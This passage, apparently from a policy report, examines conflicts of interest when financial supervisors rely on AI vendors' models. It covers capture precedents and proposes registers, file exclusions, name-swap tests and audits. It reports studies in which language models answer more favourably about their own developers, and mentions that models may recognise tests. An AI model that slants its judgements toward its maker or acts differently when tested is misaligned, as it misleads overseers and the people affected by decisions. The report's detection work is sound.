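Vendors can gain from strict rules as well as lenient ones. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund a standards body to review AI models. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, Claims Journal reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic were calling the government's existing restrictions on their models excessive. Large developers may support common rules because they think the rules are necessary, because they prefer predictable rules to improvised ones, or because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. The last motive fits Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation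 that limits competition. A supervisor that watches only for leniency would miss a strict rule that benefits its vendor.

Most authorities still depend only weakly on their vendors, because staff can work without the tools, but this dependence will grow as authorities build more of their work on one model. In the earlier example of an authority with 40 workflows, leaving the vendor cost £240,000 in staff time, so a decision that ended the relationship would cost the authority roughly that much. Preparing to leave therefore makes an authority more independent as well as more resilient.

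**The effect on decisions.** No study appears to have tested whether financial supervisors treat their AI vendors differently from other companies. The closest evidence concerns officials who later work for the other side, and it is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied SEC lawyers who left for law firms that defend clients against the agency. On average, these lawyers had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill, though those based in Washington showed signs of leniency. By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

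The US halt on Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because supplying several financial authorities gave the company no visible protection. But the President made the decision, so it doesn't show how the authorities would have treated Anthropic on their own. The halt suggests that politicians can have more power over an authority than any supplier has.

### Three precedents

**Nasdaq and the CFTC.** In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it would replace a surveillance system from the 1990s with software from Nasdaq, which would become its main detection tool. Nasdaq runs stock exchanges and sells similar software to other exchanges and to brokers. Its US exchanges mostly answer to the SEC, so Nasdaq isn't central to the CFTC's remit. Nobody appears to have checked whether the CFTC has since treated Nasdaq or its clients more leniently. The more practical concern for a supervisor may be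 that many firms know from their own systems what this kind of software detects.

The asset manager BlackRock has advised or worked for several central banks. In 2014 the European Central Bank hired it to help design a programme for buying asset-backed securities. In 2020 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired it to buy corporate bonds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) during the pandemic. Roughly half of the ETFs that the Federal Reserve bought early on were BlackRock's own, but BlackRock was the largest provider of such funds, so any neutral buyer would have bought many of them. The New York Fed published the contracts, and BlackRock agreed not to profit from fees on its own funds. Outsiders could therefore check the terms, but they could not check what BlackRock's staff learned from the work.

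Also in 2020, the European Commission paid BlackRock €280,000 for a study on how to build environmental and social risks into banking rules. BlackRock manages investments in many of the banks and energy companies those rules would affect. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission should have examined this conflict more rigorously before awarding the contract. She did not find maladministration, because the procurement rules gave officials too little guidance on such conflicts. Her inquiry did not examine whether the study itself was biased. She also noted that BlackRock's unusually low bid could look like an attempt to gain influence. The same concern arises when AI vendors offer their models to public agencies for $1 a year.

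**Credit ratings** are the most worrying of the three. From 1975 the SEC used the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed, and other authorities and the international Basel rules for banks later used ratings in similar ways. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. According to the official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, which took years.

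The ratings episode shows how hard it is to remove a private company's judgement once the rules depend on it. A supervisor would take a similar risk if it wrote one vendor's risk score into a capital requirement, or told banks that a particular model met its standards. The episode is not an example of a supplier capturing its client, because issuers, not supervisors, paid for the ratings.

### Do models go easy on their own developer?

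An AI tool could bias a decision even if nobody at the vendor or the supervisor intended it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), the best test so far, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. It used 25 prompts, such as questions about whether an article was right or what it implied about the company's chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5.

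A raw comparison would be misleading, because some models are kinder about everything and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore estimated

*Y* = *μ* + *model* + *story* + *judge* + *prompt* + *θ* × *own* + *error*

where *Y* is the favourability of an answer, *μ* is the overall average, and the next four terms remove the usual effect of each model, story, judge and prompt. *Own* is +½ if the story is about the model's developer and −½ if it isn't. The coefficient *θ* then measures the extra kindness that a company's models show towards that company. It would be 1 if they were as favourable as possible about their own developer and as unfavourable as possible about all others.

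| Developer | *θ* | 95% confidence interval | Same shift on the 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

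The effect is clear for the first four companies. For Anthropic and OpenAI it is also small, and an examiner reading a single answer would not notice it. It could matter in a tool that sorts thousands of files by a threshold, because a small shift moves the files closest to the threshold across it. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance and found no sign that the judging models favoured their own makers. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial. That may be progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models wrote that a story might be part of a test, for instance that someone had fabricated a document to make Anthropic look bad.

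The experiment can't show why the models do this. A developer might train a model to protect the company, either deliberately or accidentally through favourable text in the training data, or the model might develop the tendency by itself. Finke and Casper point out that, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be cautious about causing the company reputational harm. Claude should also be even-handed under the same principles.

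Other results depend on the task. In a test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and estimated how likely language models were to lead to it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini's results disfavoured Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that older models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had been given. For example, a model told it was the fictional "Kingo" favoured Kingo's fictional maker. A tool's instructions may therefore influence its bias, and the supervisor or its integrator can change those instructions.

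None of these experiments used supervisory files, but a supervisor can run its own. It could take 300 past files about problems with AI systems at banks and make two copies of each, identical except that one names the tool's own vendor as the supplier and the other names a rival. In a hypothetical example, the tool flags 210 files with the rival's name and 195 with its own vendor's, including 24 flagged only under the rival's name and nine only under the vendor's. McNemar's test on those 33 files gives a p-value of about 0.014, so the names probably affect the result. Removing company names from the files would help, although a model may still recognise its maker's product from the description. Removing names also would not correct models' tendency to favour text by other models in the same family, which *Play Favorites* (2025) found for some developers.

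### Common replies

Supervisors can choose suppliers through open competition, sometimes with blind scoring, as the FCA says it did with Palantir. This makes it harder to award a contract as a favour, but it has no effect after the award, when the authority knows who its supplier is and would find it expensive to leave.

Keeping the staff who buy the tool off cases about the vendor reduces the pressure on examiners, who may not know or care when the contract comes up for renewal. But both teams answer to the same chief executive, who may have promised the board that the tool will succeed. Small authorities also have few people who understand language models, and those people probably chose the tool. If the authority keeps them off every case about the vendor, it may have to ask the vendor to explain the technology.

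The most persuasive reply is that supervisors have long bought from companies they oversee or may have to investigate. They write their reports in Microsoft Word and look up prices on Bloomberg terminals. In 2012 the SEC hired Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, to build the system it uses to study high-frequency trading, which the SEC couldn't easily have built alone. A ban on such purchases would leave many authorities with worse tools.

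Unlike a word processor, an AI tool can influence a supervisor's judgment, for example by rating a complaint about the tool's own vendor as weak. This matters much more for a tool that ranks firms than for one that translates letters, so the rules should be strictest for tools that influence who gets investigated.

### A working procedure

**The authority should keep a register of vendor interests.** For each vendor, the register lists the authority's contracts with it, the supervised firms that use its models, its large shareholders, and every pending decision that could affect it. Someone outside the technology team should be responsible for the register and update it each quarter, and whenever a vendor lists its shares or changes owner. Anthropic named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the sources of its prospectus, so two large supervised banks had a stake in the success of its share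 sale. The register could include a share sale's underwriters for a year.

**The tool should not summarise, score or rank files about its vendor**, the vendor's main competitors or the vendor's significant investors. The authority has to define "significant", because almost every large asset manager will own some shares in a publicly traded vendor through index funds. A rule that covered any shareholding would make the tool useless for supervising asset managers. A threshold of 5% is reasonable because US law requires most investors above that level to disclose their holding. Smaller stakes can also matter if they are a large part of the investor's wealth, so the register's owner should be able to add names. The software should block excluded files automatically, since a busy examiner won't check the register each time.

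**Limits on moves to vendors.** US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving if they had recently been responsible for examining it, but it doesn't stop them from joining the bank's AI vendor. An authority can write a similar restriction into the contracts of staff who select, validate or investigate a vendor, and require them to report job talks as soon as the talks begin. A ban of six to twelve months is probably long enough. A long ban would drive away some people with AI skills, who have other options, and leave the authority more dependent on vendors' expertise. The evidence on job moves is mixed and doesn't justify a ban for all staff.

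**Supervisory authorities should publish their contracts with AI vendors.** The public version should include the price, any discount, the length of the contract, the name of the underlying model and the tasks the tool performs. The authority can withhold alert thresholds and security details. It should also publish a list of senior officials' meetings with the vendor, including briefings like those on Mythos. The authority can make publication a condition of the tender to settle any objection from vendors that rivals will see their prices.

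**Outside audit.** Once a year, a public audit office or another supervisor checks the logs to see whether excluded files reached the tool, repeats the test with swapped names, and reviews decisions that affected the vendor. There may be only two or three such decisions a year, too few for statistical analysis, so the auditor has to read the reasons for each one and compare them with those in similar cases about other companies. Large consultancies often have partnerships with AI vendors, so the authority should ask about these before hiring one as an auditor.

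A register and a published contract would be enough for an authority that uses a chatbot to polish letters. An authority whose tool helps choose which firms to examine needs all five measures.

### A bank that uses the supervisor's model

In a hypothetical case, a conduct supervisor uses Vendor X's model to flag complaints. The supervisor opens a review of a bank that uses the same model in a chatbot for customers who are behind on their mortgages. Complaints suggest that the chatbot often fails to tell these customers about their right to ask for a payment break.

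The register shows that the supervisor's contract with Vendor X is up for renewal in two months. The head of technology, who championed the contract, takes no part in the case, and nobody on the case team works on the renewal. The supervisor extends the contract by three months on the same terms so that nobody has to negotiate with Vendor X during the review.

The software blocks the complaints tool from the case. The team decides to have people read the files rather than use a model from Vendor Y, which competes for the same banks and would gain from a damaging finding. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 200 conversations and agree that 60 of them, or 30%, misled the customer. The true share is probably between 24% and 37%.

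The team then has to find out why. Vendor X knows the model best, so the team sends it written questions, keeps the answers in the case file and tests whatever it can. Vendor X blames the bank's documents. The team adds the missing page about payment breaks to the chatbot's documents and reruns the 60 conversations. The chatbot now answers correctly in 48 of them, so Vendor X was mostly right, but 12 customers would still have received a misleading answer. The bank is responsible for all 60, because it chose the documents and should have tested the chatbot before using it with people in financial difficulty.

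To prove their independence, staff could punish the bank too harshly. Before the official in charge decides on a penalty, a colleague from another department compares the proposal with earlier cases in which banks misled customers by letter or phone. In the published decision, the supervisor states that it uses the same model and describes how it kept its own tool out of the case.

Once the reviewers have locked their judgements, the supervisor's validators run the complaints tool on the 60 misleading conversations as a separate test. It flags 27 of them, and 28 after the validators remove every mention of Vendor X. The tool doesn't seem to be biased towards its maker, but it misses more than half of the misleading conversations, probably because it shares the chatbot's blind spots. The validators tell the team that handles mortgage complaints, which starts rereading the files the tool did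 not flag.
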